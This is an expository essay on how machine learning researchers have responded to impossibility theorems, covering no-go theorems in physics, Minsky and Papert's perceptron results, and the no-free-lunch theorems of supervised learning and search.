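# How machine learning researchers have responded to impossibility theorems about their own methods

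## What an impossibility theorem says and how a field can respond

Machine learning is the part of computer science in which programs work out how to do a task from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method can meet a stated set of requirements under stated assumptions. Machine learning has many such theorems, and several concern things its researchers badly wanted: a learner that does best on every problem, a risk score that is fair in every sense, a way to recover the hidden factors behind unlabelled data, and a score for each input feature that reliably explains what a model did. Researchers continue to prove new ones. *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026), a paper on models that process long sequences, adds another and presents it alongside three famous earlier ones from economics and computer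 networking.

Mathematicians can usually agree on whether the proof of an impossibility theorem is correct. How a field should respond is much less settled, partly because of the form these theorems take.

### A goal joined to assumptions

In 1837 Pierre Wantzel proved that nobody can divide an arbitrary angle into three equal parts using only a compass and an unmarked straightedge. The goal is the division into thirds, and the assumptions are the two tools. The computer scientist Lipton (2009), in *Are Impossibility Proofs Possible?*, points out that a ruler with two marks or a piece of string is enough to do it. Wantzel's proof is still correct, but it doesn't apply to these other tools. Lipton advises treating a proof that no method of one kind can solve a problem as a reason to look hard at methods of other kinds.

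Other impossibility theorems have the same form. They derive a contradiction from a goal and some assumptions, so at least one of these must be given up, but the proof does not determine which. Physicists call such results no-go theorems, and *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (2026) defines them as proofs that a set of assumptions conflicts with a theory's predictions.

The choice is easy to miss when a theorem is presented as "pick two of three", which is how *The Impossibility Triangle* presents its predecessors. One of them is about computers on a network that must all settle on the same value. The three requirements are that they finish, that they agree, and that the value is a legitimate one. But the proof also assumes that messages can take arbitrarily long and that one computer may crash. Lynch (2025), one of the theorem's three authors, recalls in her memoir *Building a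 Theory of Distributed Systems* that when messages travel in regular rounds, computers can agree in *f* + 1 rounds despite *f* failures. The assumption about timing is therefore a fourth thing that can be given up, and the triangle leaves it out.

A way around an impossibility theorem may also turn out to be useless. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) states that its result does not hold when its assumptions fail, but its only example is a trivial case in which the pieces of knowledge that a model combines already agree.

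### Dardashti's analysis of no-go theorems

The most careful account of these choices comes from the philosophy of physics, in Dardashti's *No-Go Theorems* (2021), which works from an episode in the 1960s. Particle physicists knew two kinds of symmetry: external ones, which act on space and time and are associated with a particle's mass and spin, and internal ones, which exchange kinds of particle, such as protons and neutrons. They hoped to merge the two, partly to explain why protons and neutrons differ slightly in mass and partly because earlier unifications had succeeded. A series of theorems, ending with one by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula in 1967, showed that a theory could include both kinds but not mix them, and work on the merger largely stopped.

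Between 1971 and 1974, three groups combined spacetime and internal symmetries despite Coleman and Mandula's theorem, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. Coleman and Mandula had listed five conditions, but they had also assumed, without listing it, that symmetries form an ordinary Lie algebra, the standard mathematical structure for continuous symmetries. The three groups used a more general structure, the graded Lie algebra, which had been in the mathematical literature since the 1950s.

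Dardashti separates five elements in a no-go theorem. There is the goal (G). There are the physical assumptions (P) that go into the derivation, and background assumptions (B), well-supported beliefs that stay out of the derivation but may collide with its result. The framework (F) is the setting of the question: pure mathematics, a particular theory, or a simplified model. The mathematical structure (M) is whatever represents the assumptions, such as the Lie algebra above. A no-go theorem is a contradiction between what follows from P, M and F on one side and G or B on the other, and Dardashti writes the upshot as

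¬G ∨ ¬P ∨ ¬B ∨ ¬F ∨ ¬M

which reads "not the goal, or not the physical assumptions", and so on down the list. Dardashti offers it as a map of routes more than as strict logic, because a change to one element usually forces changes in the others.

A field can respond to an impossibility theorem by giving up the goal and treating the matter as closed. Physicists did this with Coleman and Mandula's theorem, and for some thirty years with John von Neumann's 1932 proof that no hidden variables lie beneath quantum mechanics. What a physicist loses by giving up the goal depends on why they wanted it. One trying to explain a measurement loses something different from one looking for a convenient way to calculate. A proof against a demanding goal also does not rule out weaker ones. Bell's theorem shows that, on the standard picture of reality, no theory without influences between distant events can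 match quantum mechanics, but it does not by itself settle whether an ordinary computer could simulate the same results.

Rejecting a physical assumption leads to a conclusion about the world. A theorist can give up less by splitting the assumption into parts and rejecting only one. Rejecting a background assumption usually means giving up far more. For Bell's theorem, it would mean denying predictions that experiments have confirmed.

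Rejecting the framework or the mathematical structure is different, because it makes little sense to call either of them impossible. Rejecting the framework means asking the question in another one. Itamar Pitowsky did this in 1989 when he treated Bell's inequalities as a purely mathematical test of whether a set of probabilities obeys the classical axioms, which made the conclusion one about probability. Rejecting the mathematical structure means trying another, as the inventors of supersymmetry did.

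Catani, van der Schaaf and Barbosa (2026), in *Bell's go theorem*, have tried this on Bell's theorem. The standard picture treats the elements of reality as points, each of which fixes an answer to every measurement, including measurements that nobody can make together. Catani and colleagues replace the points with overlapping parts that answer only some measurements, and they preserve locality by giving up one of the ordinary laws of probability for incompatible measurements. So far they have proved that such models exist for Bell's experiment, but the models allow correlations of any strength from Bell's limit of 2 up to the arithmetical maximum of 4, while quantum theory allows only up to about 2.83. Whether the models can be extended to all of quantum theory is still open.

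Dardashti argues that the lessons people have usually drawn from no-go theorems do not follow from them. To conclude that a goal is impossible, one has to be certain of everything else in the derivation. At the start nobody is, least of all about the choice of mathematics, which experiments hardly constrain. Two scientists who trust different elements of the same proof can therefore draw different conclusions from it without either making a mistake. So at first a no-go theorem is best read as a list of things to try, and the case for real impossibility grows as the alternatives fail. Dardashti concludes that these theorems are excellent for developing theories but, at first, unreliable as reasons to stop research.

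The part about stopping research has better support than the part about developing theories. None of the three groups that found supersymmetry had set out to merge the two kinds of symmetry, and none of their original papers mentioned Coleman and Mandula. The theorem didn't help these groups get past it, but it did hold back people who took it seriously. Dardashti chose the other examples, which are also theorems that physicists later got around, as illustrations, so they cannot show how often physicists get around such theorems.

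### When the requirements are human choices

Many assumptions in machine learning are decisions about what a method should guarantee and what data it should handle, so they are easier to revise than a physicist's assumptions, which are mostly claims about nature. In this respect, machine learning is closer to voting theory and network engineering than to physics.

Arrow's theorem, in economics, shows that no rule for turning individual rankings into a group ranking meets a short list of democratic requirements, including that no single voter dictates the result. Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, compare the requirements to the dials of a combination lock, and Arrow's result to a proof that one combination does not open it. Their example is the US Forest Service, which in the mid-1990s had to plan land use around a proposed oil and gas lease in the Shoshone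 National Forest while taking account of stakeholders who disagreed. Arrow's theorem applied in principle, but the agency went on using participatory planning, and according to Freeborn and colleagues the plans became more sustainable.

The philosophers give two reasons why this was sensible. The legal process put the alternatives in a natural order, and when preferences are restricted to fit such an order, a majority winner exists. Arrow's assumption that voters may rank the options in any order therefore did not hold. The more basic reason is that the agency needed a plan that stakeholders would not challenge, and a procedure they saw as fair and transparent could be enough for that, even if it did not meet the theorem's technical goal. This explanation is the philosophers' reconstruction, but it shows that carrying on after an impossibility theorem need not be a sign of ignorance.

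In *A Hundred Impossibility Proofs for Distributed Computing*, Nancy Lynch (1989) surveyed more than a hundred proofs about what networked computers cannot do and asked what use they were. Such proofs can tell people when to stop looking for an algorithm, but Lynch thought that most system developers, shown a proof that their task was impossible, would keep trying because they have "some flexibility in their goals". If they cannot guarantee success, they may settle for a high probability of it, and the theorem may lead them to describe more carefully what their system does.

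Lynch's other answers concern theorists. An impossibility proof needs a precise model, so writing one forces hidden assumptions into the open. Lynch and two colleagues had proved a limit on reliable messaging over unreliable channels, and their proof assumed a bound on how many packets a message takes in the best case. Other researchers showed that this seemingly minor assumption mattered by finding an algorithm that violates it and escapes the limit. The algorithm is useless in practice, since each later message needs more packets than the one before. Impossibility proofs can also prompt people to find ways around them. Lynch cites randomized algorithms that do what no deterministic algorithm can do as efficiently, or at all.

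The 2025 memoir reproduces a prize citation that describes the response to Lynch's best-known theorem, the one about networked computers agreeing on a value. According to the citation, designers became clearer about the circumstances in which their systems work, while theorists changed either the assumptions about the network or the statement of the problem. Prize citations tend to favor the work they honor, but this account matches the pattern Lynch described in 1989.

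### Four terms

A worst-case claim is about the least favourable case that the assumptions allow, which may be rare in practice. The classic example in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms* is the simplex method, a standard procedure for optimisation problems, which takes exponential time on the worst inputs but works well on the ones people have. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) warns that worst-case analysis can also rank algorithms in the wrong order.

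A relaxation replaces a requirement with a weaker one, such as "nearly equal" instead of "equal". For example, computers on a network without reliable timing cannot guarantee exact agreement if one of them may fail, but Lynch and colleagues showed that they can still bring their numbers within any desired distance of each other.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations of the data to others that fit equally well. For example, a learner that favours simple rules predicts 8 after seeing 2, 4, 6, although infinitely many other rules fit those numbers and continue differently. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) credits Tom Mitchell with a 1980 version of the argument, an early one, that learning needs such a preference because the data alone cannot decide between these explanations. The preference can be "soft", a term *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*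 (2025) uses for biases that favour some solutions without excluding the rest.

An answer is identifiable if it is the only one that fits the available data, ignoring differences that do not matter. Someone who knows only that two numbers sum to 10 cannot identify them, because 3 and 7 fit as well as 4 and 6.

### Three outcomes, and how to tell them apart

A field's practice has *changed* if researchers stop or replace it after an impossibility theorem about their methods. They have *reframed* the practice if they continue it but restate its goal or assumptions. The practice is *unchanged* if they continue as before.

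Responses are easiest to observe in papers. Authors who drop a claim or abandon a method have changed, authors who weaken a claim or state what they assume have reframed, and authors who cite the theorem but claim what they always claimed have done neither. Papers are weak evidence, since adding a citation takes little effort. Software tools are stronger evidence because altering them takes work. Removing a method from a library or replaces its default suggests change, while adding a setting for how far to relax a requirement suggests reframing. What users do matters most and is the hardest to observe. It takes surveys, audits or records of working systems to find out whether they gave up a method, kept it for a more modest purpose, or noticed nothing.

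A field may well reframe its claims in papers while its users carry on as before. Lynch's developers fall under reframing even if they never change their code, because they claim less for it. The Forest Service falls under unchanged, though it has a decent reason for not changing.

A change that follows a theorem may also have other causes. The CAP theorem shows that a database spread over many machines cannot both give up-to-date answers and always respond when the network between them fails. *A Critique of the CAP Theorem* (2015) reports that practitioners used the theorem to criticise designs, and that it encouraged them to question whether they needed strict consistency. But specialists had known about the trade-off since the 1970s, and it drew attention again in the early 2000s, when commercial websites needed to be available everywhere. The proof may have given designers a justification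 for something they already had reason to do.

Machine learning researchers have held at least six views on how a field should respond to an impossibility theorem. The views overlap, and a researcher can hold different ones about different theorems.

| View | What gives way | Case |
|---|---|---|
| The theorem should end a line of work | The goal | Perceptrons, an early kind of neural network |
| Researchers can set the theorem aside when its assumptions do not fit the world | The assumptions | No free lunch: no learner beats the others across all possible problems |
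| The theorem forces a choice between requirements | One of the requirements | Fairness criteria for risk scores |
| The theorem names a missing assumption | The hope of doing without it | Disentangled representations, encodings in which each coordinate follows one underlying factor |
| The theorem should rewrite the goal | The wording of the goal | Private statistics, clustering, and hallucination (false statements by language models) |
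| The theorem calls for narrower questions | The breadth of the question | Feature attribution, scores for how much each input contributed to a model's output |

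## The view that a theorem should end a line of work: perceptrons

The case for stopping is that a proof spares people a search that cannot succeed. Before Wantzel proved that not every angle can be trisected with compass and straightedge, anyone who failed to find a general method could suppose that a cleverer construction existed, and no number of failures would have shown otherwise. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, apply the point to artificial intelligence. They collect more than forty results, not all of them proved, and treat them as "guidelines, reminders, and warnings" for people who work on AI safety and policy. They argue that a field that knows what is impossible can direct its effort better even when nobody knows what a solution would look like. The same reasoning, taken further, leads to the argument that AI alignment research should give way to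 other work.

The survey doesn't go that far. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that one theorem about the uncontrollability of AI holds only "under degenerate conditions", and they conclude that some theorems are too specific, or rest on too many unstated assumptions, to apply widely. So a theorem is a reason to stop only if the project falls under its assumptions. People who discuss this question usually cite the perceptron, but the most promising part of that project fell outside the theorems' assumptions.

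### Exclusive-or

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, published the first important papers on the perceptron, a machine that learned to sort images into classes, in 1958. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991), a doctoral thesis that draws on interviews with the people involved, describes the first hardware version. It had a grid of 400 input units, 512 intermediate units that each took signals from up to 40 points of the grid, and 8 output units. Each output unit multiplied its incoming signals by weights, added the results and switched on if the total passed a threshold. Training adjusted these weights after mistakes but left the earlier connections unchanged, which is why researchers now call the machine a single-layer perceptron.

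Rosenblatt also had a reassuring theorem. If any setting of the weights does the task, training will find one after a finite number of corrections. The theorem leaves open which tasks have such a setting.

The simplest task without one is exclusive-or, which means answering 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Call the inputs *x*₁ and *x*₂, their weights *w*₁ and *w*₂, and let the bias *b* be the threshold with its sign reversed. The perceptron answers 1 when *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + *b* is greater than 0, and otherwise 0. Exclusive-or therefore requires four things at once:

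| Inputs | Right answer | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | *b* ≤ 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | *w*₁ + *b* > 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | *w*₂ + *b* > 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *b* ≤ 0 |

Adding the two middle conditions gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* > 0. Adding the first and the last gives *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b* ≤ 0. These contradict each other, so no weights and bias satisfy all four conditions. When plotted, the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, and no straight line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other.

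Specialists knew this long before it became famous. Olazaran found that a 1961 review by J. K. Hawkins used exclusive-or as the standard example. Hawkins added that the share of logical functions a single layer can compute shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows.

### Parity and connectedness

The theorems that made the perceptron's limits famous concern whole images and a more powerful machine. In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) keep the weighted vote at the end but let the intermediate units be detectors of almost any kind, each giving a yes or no based on the points it takes as input. They need to restrict the detectors somehow, because a detector that took in the whole image could compute the answer alone and make the vote unnecessary. One of their restrictions limits how many points any detector may take as input. They call the largest number of points used by any one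 detector the perceptron's order, and ask what order a task requires.

Detectors that each look at only three points are enough to tell whether a figure is convex, however large the image, because a figure fails to be convex only if it contains two points with a gap somewhere on the line between them. Parity, which is whether the number of black points is odd, is the worst case because at least one detector has to look at every point. (Exclusive-or is parity for an image of two points.) Connectedness, which is whether a figure is all in one piece, is nearly as bad. The number of points that some detectors must look at grows without limit as the image grows, and it would reach many hundreds on a grid of 100 by 100 points whose opposite edges join up.

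The proof for connectedness is easiest when each detector covers only a small patch. Minsky and Papert use four figures that differ only at their two ends. For example, each figure could have three long parallel bars, with the middle bar joined at each end to either the top bar or the bottom one. If the two joins go to different bars, the figure is in one piece. If both go to the same bar, the other bar is separate and the figure is in two pieces. No detector covers both ends, so switching the left join changes the total vote by the same amount whatever the right join is. The votes for the two connected figures therefore have the same sum as the votes for the two disconnected ones. But both connected figures must exceed the threshold and neither disconnected figure can, so the first sum would have to be larger. The exclusive-or proof reaches the same contradiction, with inputs in place of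 joins.

Minsky and Papert also thought that people took too much comfort from Rosenblatt's learning theorem. A machine with finitely many settings can always find the right one by trying them all, so the important question is how long learning takes. They showed that for some geometric tasks, the time grows faster than exponentially with the size of the image. This result supports their best argument for stopping, which is that there is no good in experiments that ignore limits which appear "as soon as the small model is scaled up". A small machine that works can mislead its builders about a large one, and a proof can warn them before they build the large one.

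### One more layer

One extra unit between the inputs and the output lets a perceptron compute exclusive-or. The unit switches on only when both inputs are 1. Each input also connects directly to the output with a weight of 1, the extra unit connects to the output with a weight of −2, and the output's threshold is 0.5. When one input is active, the total is 1, which exceeds the threshold, and when both are active, the total is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which does not. Researchers now call such a unit hidden because it is neither an input nor an output.

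Hawkins had already stated in a 1961 review that networks with several layers can compute any logical function, but nobody had a reliable way to train them. When a single-layer perceptron gives a wrong answer, it is obvious which way to move each weight, because every adjustable weight feeds straight into the output. With a hidden layer, the error still appears at the output, but the trainer doesn't know what each hidden unit should have done. Bernard Widrow, an engineer at Stanford, tried a rule that changed as few hidden units as possible and reported some success with three of them. He told Olazaran that the group then "tried, and tried, and tried, but never succeeded" in finding a general method.

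Minsky and Papert's book contains only a short passage on networks with several layers, and it proves nothing about them. They saw no reason to expect the perceptron's virtues, including its learning theorem, to carry over to these networks, and gave their "intuitive judgement that the extension is sterile". But they called confirming or rejecting this judgement an important research problem, and said that someone might discover a powerful convergence theorem. O'Toole (2026), in *Quote Origin*, calls the remark the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. The judgement was wrong, but Minsky and Papert had presented it as a guess.

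### Who had already left

In *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, Olazaran (1996) disputes the popular story that the book ended neural network research for more than a decade. People did come to read the proofs as showing that neural networks could make no further progress. But Olazaran attributes that reading to the rise of symbolic AI, a rival approach in which computers are programmed to manipulate symbols by explicit rules, and whose researchers by then had funding and authority to defend.

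The dates in the 1991 thesis are the strongest evidence against the popular story. Widrow's group gave up on neural networks around 1965 or 1966. Its learning rule for single units was working well in adaptive antennas, which tune out interference, and Widrow remembers choosing between something that worked and something that frustrated everyone. A second group, at the Stanford Research Institute, stopped at about the same time, when its money was running out and it had also failed to train more than one layer. The group hired one of Minsky's students to teach its members the programming language of symbolic AI, and went on to build the well-known mobile robot Shakey. So two of the three main American projects had changed direction about three years before the book appeared.

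Rosenblatt carried on, but with less and less money. Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research, Rosenblatt's main sponsor, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt was failing to attract more funds well before the book came out. The Navy office could offer about $40,000 or $50,000, while the Pentagon's research agency, ARPA, could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, and ARPA had chosen symbolic AI. Federal science budgets also grew more slowly from about 1965, and an amendment to the Pentagon's 1970 budget restricted military research money to work with direct military relevance. A Cornell colleague blamed that amendment for the loss of Rosenblatt's last grants. Rosenblatt died in a boating accident in 1971, still working on a perceptron that was meant to see, hear and speak.

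Minsky and Papert's arguments could have had some influence despite these dates, because they circulated long before the book. Minsky had argued in print in 1961 that perceptrons with random connections would probably never recognise figures made of two separate parts, and he had been quarrelling with Rosenblatt at conferences since the late 1950s. Charles Rosen, of the Stanford Research Institute group, recalled that Minsky "knocked the hell out of our perceptron business". Olazaran accepts that the criticism deepened the crisis of the mid-1960s, but it is hard to say by how much. The interviews date from about 1989, more than twenty years after the events and during a revival that gave everyone a reason to explain themselves, and the account of Rosenblatt's funding relies largely on the memories of two officials. There is better evidence for the failure to train several layers, since Widrow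 and members of the Stanford Research Institute group all describe it, and one of the group admitted it in a book published in 1965.

Rosenblatt had also acknowledged the limits. In 1962 Rosenblatt listed fifteen open problems, and was most pessimistic about telling a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations. The disagreement was about what the limits meant. The mathematician David Block, a colleague of Rosenblatt's, replied to the book in 1970 that the simple perceptron had only been a "temporary handhold" on the way to networks with more layers and feedback. Block added that people are also bad at parity and connectedness and that, for example, nobody can see at a glance whether the number of dots in a newspaper photograph is odd. This is a fair answer about parity but a less convincing one about connectedness, because people easily see where one ordinary object stops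 and the next begins, and Rosenblatt had wanted the perceptron to do the same.

Olazaran concludes that nothing in Minsky and Papert's criticism was intrinsically more compelling than the replies. His conclusion is true of their forecast about multilayer networks but not of their theorems, which nobody refuted. Widrow complained that the theorems were irrelevant because they described machines much simpler than the ones the Stanford group had been working on.

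### How the proof grew, and how the story changed

The book itself caused some of the overreading. Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, admits that there was "some hostility in the energy behind the research" and that part of the motive was to stop money and effort from going to misguided applications. Papert also concedes that the book misleadingly suggested that single-layer networks were the heart of the approach. Readers then took it as proof that the whole approach was dead. The book demonstrated much less, and more than half of it was about what perceptrons can do. Papert blames a habit in AI of looking for one universal mechanism and judging each candidate as a whole, which led people to read a careful account of what a machine can and cannot do as a rejection of it. Competition for grants made the habit worse, because researchers had to promise sponsors general results.

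Back-propagation supplied the missing training method in the 1980s. It replaces the units' abrupt on-off switch with a smooth response, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the output. The program can then work backwards from the error, layer by layer, and calculate which way to move each weight. Exclusive-or was an obvious test. Papert describes a network, from the book that became the revival's manifesto, that learned the task after 2,232 repetitions of its training cycle. He was unimpressed by the pace and still thought the claims for the new networks were seriously exaggerated. Networks with many layers have since become the standard method of machine learning.

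The revival also changed how people told the history. Papert parodies the new version as a fairy tale in which two huntsmen, Minsky and Papert, set out to kill Snow White so that her sister can keep the Pentagon's money. That story is more dramatic than what happened, which was that several groups got stuck on the same training problem and found other work. It also credits the book with ending a field that had mostly dispersed already. Olazaran takes the rewriting as further evidence that the proofs had always been open to more than one conclusion.

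Researchers in the 1980s got past the theorems by dropping the assumption of a single layer of adjustable weights. They also stopped requiring a guarantee like Rosenblatt's that training will find a solution whenever one exists, since back-propagation doesn't offer one. The theorems still hold for the machines they describe, and anyone planning in 1969 to detect connectedness with a larger single-layer perceptron would have done well to stop. The case against multilayer networks, by contrast, consisted of several years of failed attempts and the guess of two experts. People treated it as a verdict on the whole programme because it appeared in the same book as proofs about a simpler class of models.

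## The view that a theorem can be set aside when its assumptions do not fit the world: no free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems of the 1990s show that, averaged over all possible tasks, every learning method does exactly as well as every other, and no better than guessing. Unlike Minsky and Papert's theorems, which were about particular tasks that people wanted a machine to do, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece, these theorems also cover an enormous number of tasks that nobody would ever want done. If the average described the problems people actually have, there would be no point in looking for better learners. Researchers usually reply that it doesn't, and that they can therefore set the theorems aside.

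### The theorems

The best-known no-free-lunch theorem about supervised learning, which is learning from labelled examples, comes from a 1996 paper by David Wolpert. Schaffer had published a version in 1994, citing Wolpert's earlier work, and called it a "conservation law for generalization performance".

A very small case shows how the theorem works. Suppose there are only three possible inputs, A, B and C, and each has the label 0 or 1. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. One learner, the copier, predicts that C has the same label as B. Another, the contrarian, predicts the opposite. There are eight ways to label the three inputs:

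| A | B | C | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right in four rows out of eight, and so is any other learner. Whatever labels A and B have, exactly two rows match them, one with C labelled 0 and one with C labelled 1, so any prediction for C is right in one row and wrong in the other. The same argument works for a million inputs. Wolpert counts only mistakes on inputs outside the training examples, because otherwise a learner could get credit just for memorising.

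All prediction rules have the same average accuracy across all possible histories because they all have the same distribution of errors. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) imagine someone predicting each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty, using only the record of earlier mornings. Over three days there are 8 possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. This includes rules that learn nothing from the record, such as always predicting "tasty".

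In 1997 Wolpert and William Macready published a matching theorem about search, which means finding a good option by trying options one at a time. For example, three closed boxes, each either empty or holding a prize, have eight possible arrangements. Whichever two boxes a person opens, they find at least one prize in six of the eight. Looking in the first box before choosing the second doesn't help, because the contents of one box give no information about the others.

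The theorem also holds for some smaller sets of problems, and Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, all search algorithms do equally well on average if and only if the set is "closed under permutation", which means that shuffling the values among the options always gives another problem in the set. The three arrangements with exactly one prize form such a set, so no order of opening the boxes is better than another. But if the prize is never in the third box, the set is no longer closed, and opening the third box first wastes a turn.

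### A world of coin flips

Averaging evenly over the eight rows of the table is the same as letting a coin toss decide C's label, whatever the labels of A and B. Rao and colleagues pointed this out in a 1995 reply to Schaffer. They wrote that the even average defines a random universe "in which learning is impossible", so unsurprisingly all learners are equal there. According to Sterkenburg and Grünwald, the point goes back at least to George Boole, who observed in 1854 that someone who makes a similar assumption about the balls in a bag can learn nothing about the next ball from the earlier ones.

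Wolpert's 1996 paper was about what anyone can prove without assumptions, and Wolpert had never claimed that algorithms are equally good in practice. Some people objected that problems in the real world aren't all equally likely. Wolpert answered that an uneven weighting of problems could favour one algorithm just as easily as another, because as many of the possible weightings favour the first as favour the second. So the users of an algorithm have to show that the real world's weighting suits it.

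Sterkenburg and Grünwald think critics were too quick to accept Wolpert's demand for a formal justification. Rao and colleagues, for example, answered with a conjecture that our world has strong regularities, which is plausible but doesn't provide one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald would rather ask Wolpert to justify the uniform average over learning problems. Averaging over weightings of those problems instead doesn't help, because that average needs a justification too. They also doubt that it means anything to say that the universe assigns probabilities to learning problems.

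The objection to the uniform average is a good reason not to conclude that all learners are equally good. But it doesn't help us choose between them, since the world's structure might still be wrong for a particular learner. The objection also doesn't apply to a version of the theorem that involves no averaging, which Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David prove in a standard textbook. In this version, every learner fails at some task where another learner succeeds. The proof requires only that the learner sees no more than half of the possible inputs. The successful learner can ignore the data and always output the rule that happens to be right for that task.

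The textbook version of the theorem is a worst-case claim with modest implications. A learner that relies only on the data cannot succeed on every task, so every learner needs an inductive bias, and every inductive bias is wrong for some tasks. Researchers also need an inductive bias to recover hidden factors from unlabelled data. For ordinary supervised learning, this need raises the question of whether one bias could suit most of the tasks people care about.

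### Do real problems share a structure?

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue that one bias, a preference for simple patterns, can help across many real problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program prints them. Nearly all strings have no such short program. At most about one in a million strings of any given length can be shortened by 21 bits or more. An even average over all labellings is therefore almost entirely an average over patternless ones.

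Real labels are very different from random ones. A model that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, because one can store the model and the information needed to correct its predictions instead of the labels themselves. Goldblum and colleagues did this for several tables of data and two standard collections of small images. Most of the labels shrank so much that the researchers could rule out random labelling with extremely high confidence.

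Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether neural networks share the preference for simplicity outside the domains they were designed for. Convolutional networks are designed for images and rely on neighbouring pixels being related. The researchers took tables on subjects such as airline delays and clicks on advertisements, turned each row into an image with one pixel per column, and trained a small convolutional network on the images. Neighbouring pixels in these images were unrelated, but the network still predicted well. A mathematical bound based only on the simplicity of the trained network accounted for most of its performance.

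Language models showed the same bias toward simplicity. The researchers generated number sequences from short arithmetic formulas and measured the probability that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, assigned to each. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for a sequence got longer. GPT-3 might have learned this from human writing, so they also tested an untrained version of GPT-2, an earlier model, with random parameters. It also produced simple repeating sequences far more often than complicated ones, and it could be used to continue simple sequences correctly. Wolpert's theorem still holds for this untrained network, because its predictions are right exactly half the time when averaged over all possible sequences.

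Goldblum and colleagues conclude that people should keep discussing inductive bias, but that "the no free lunch theorems should play no part" in the discussion. The experiments support a somewhat narrower conclusion. People collect and label a dataset when they already expect the labels to be predictable, so public datasets are a sample of the problems people bring to machine learning and a biased sample of everything in nature. This bias hardly matters to someone choosing a learner, because their problem will probably come from the same source. Showing that one learner does respectably on many kinds of data is also easier than showing that specialised learners have no advantage. The researchers themselves point out that transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot carry out many simple algorithms, because they do a limited amount of computation for each input.

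### Guarantees relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's argument doesn't depend on whether the world is simple. They borrow from the philosopher Elliott Sober's reply to David Hume. Hume held that all reasoning from experience assumes that nature is uniform, and that nobody can justify this assumption without circularity. Sober replied that although every inference from experience needs some assumption, it doesn't follow that they all need the same one. Someone predicting the weather and someone reading an X-ray rely on different facts.

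The no-free-lunch theorems treat a learner as a function that takes in data and returns a prediction rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that many standard methods also take a model as input, which is the set of candidate rules the user thinks worth considering. The user's assumptions go into the model, so the method can have a justification that holds for any suitable model, even though no model is right for every problem.

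A simple guarantee of this kind, which Goldblum and colleagues also use, applies to a list of *N* candidate rules tested on *n* independent examples. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, every rule on the list satisfies

true error ≤ observed error + √((ln *N* + ln(1/*δ*)) / 2*n*)

The bound on the gap between observed and true error depends on the number of candidate models only through its logarithm, so the list can be very long. Goldblum and colleagues consider choosing among 100 million models with 20,000 test examples, and calculate that the gap will be under 3.4 percentage points with 99% confidence. (The formula gives about 2.4.) This is a reason to choose the model with the fewest observed errors rather than the one with the most.

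The formula also holds in the world of coin flips, but nearly every rule on the list will be wrong about half the time there, so the user correctly learns that the best candidate is no better than guessing. The guarantee is valid without any assumption about the world, but it doesn't ensure success. It ensures only a result close to the best on the list, and whether the list contains anything good depends on the user.

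This approach also does not justify the choice of list. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that each local assumption needs support, which will rest on further assumptions, perhaps without end. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) applies their distinction to the preference for simplicity, and finds that no set of rules, simple or not, has an absolute justification, one that holds for every problem. The approach does provide a division of labour that matches how people work. The statistician can defend the method in general, while the doctor or engineer defends the assumptions for the case at hand.

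### Wolpert's later account

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, says that nobody should read the theorems as recommending a uniform distribution. It is a tool for proving things about other distributions. The central result is a formula for how likely a search algorithm is to reach a given level of performance:

P(performance) = Σ over problems *f* of P(*f*) × D(*f*)

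P(*f*) is the probability of meeting problem *f*, and D(*f*) is the probability that the algorithm performs at that level on *f*. Only P depends on the world, and only D depends on the algorithm. An algorithm does well if it succeeds on the problems that are likely to come up, which Wolpert calls being aligned with them. A similar formula holds for supervised learning.

Wolpert's favourite example is cross-validation, the practice of choosing between learners by testing each on examples held back from its training. Anti-cross-validation chooses the learner that does worst on these tests. No scientist would use it, but the theorem implies that it performs as well as cross-validation on average, if all possible problems count equally. Wolpert therefore thinks that trust in cross-validation must rest on some assumption about which problems are likely, and that nobody has written this assumption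 down. Even researchers who disagree about whether to prefer smooth functions or short programs accept testing on new data.

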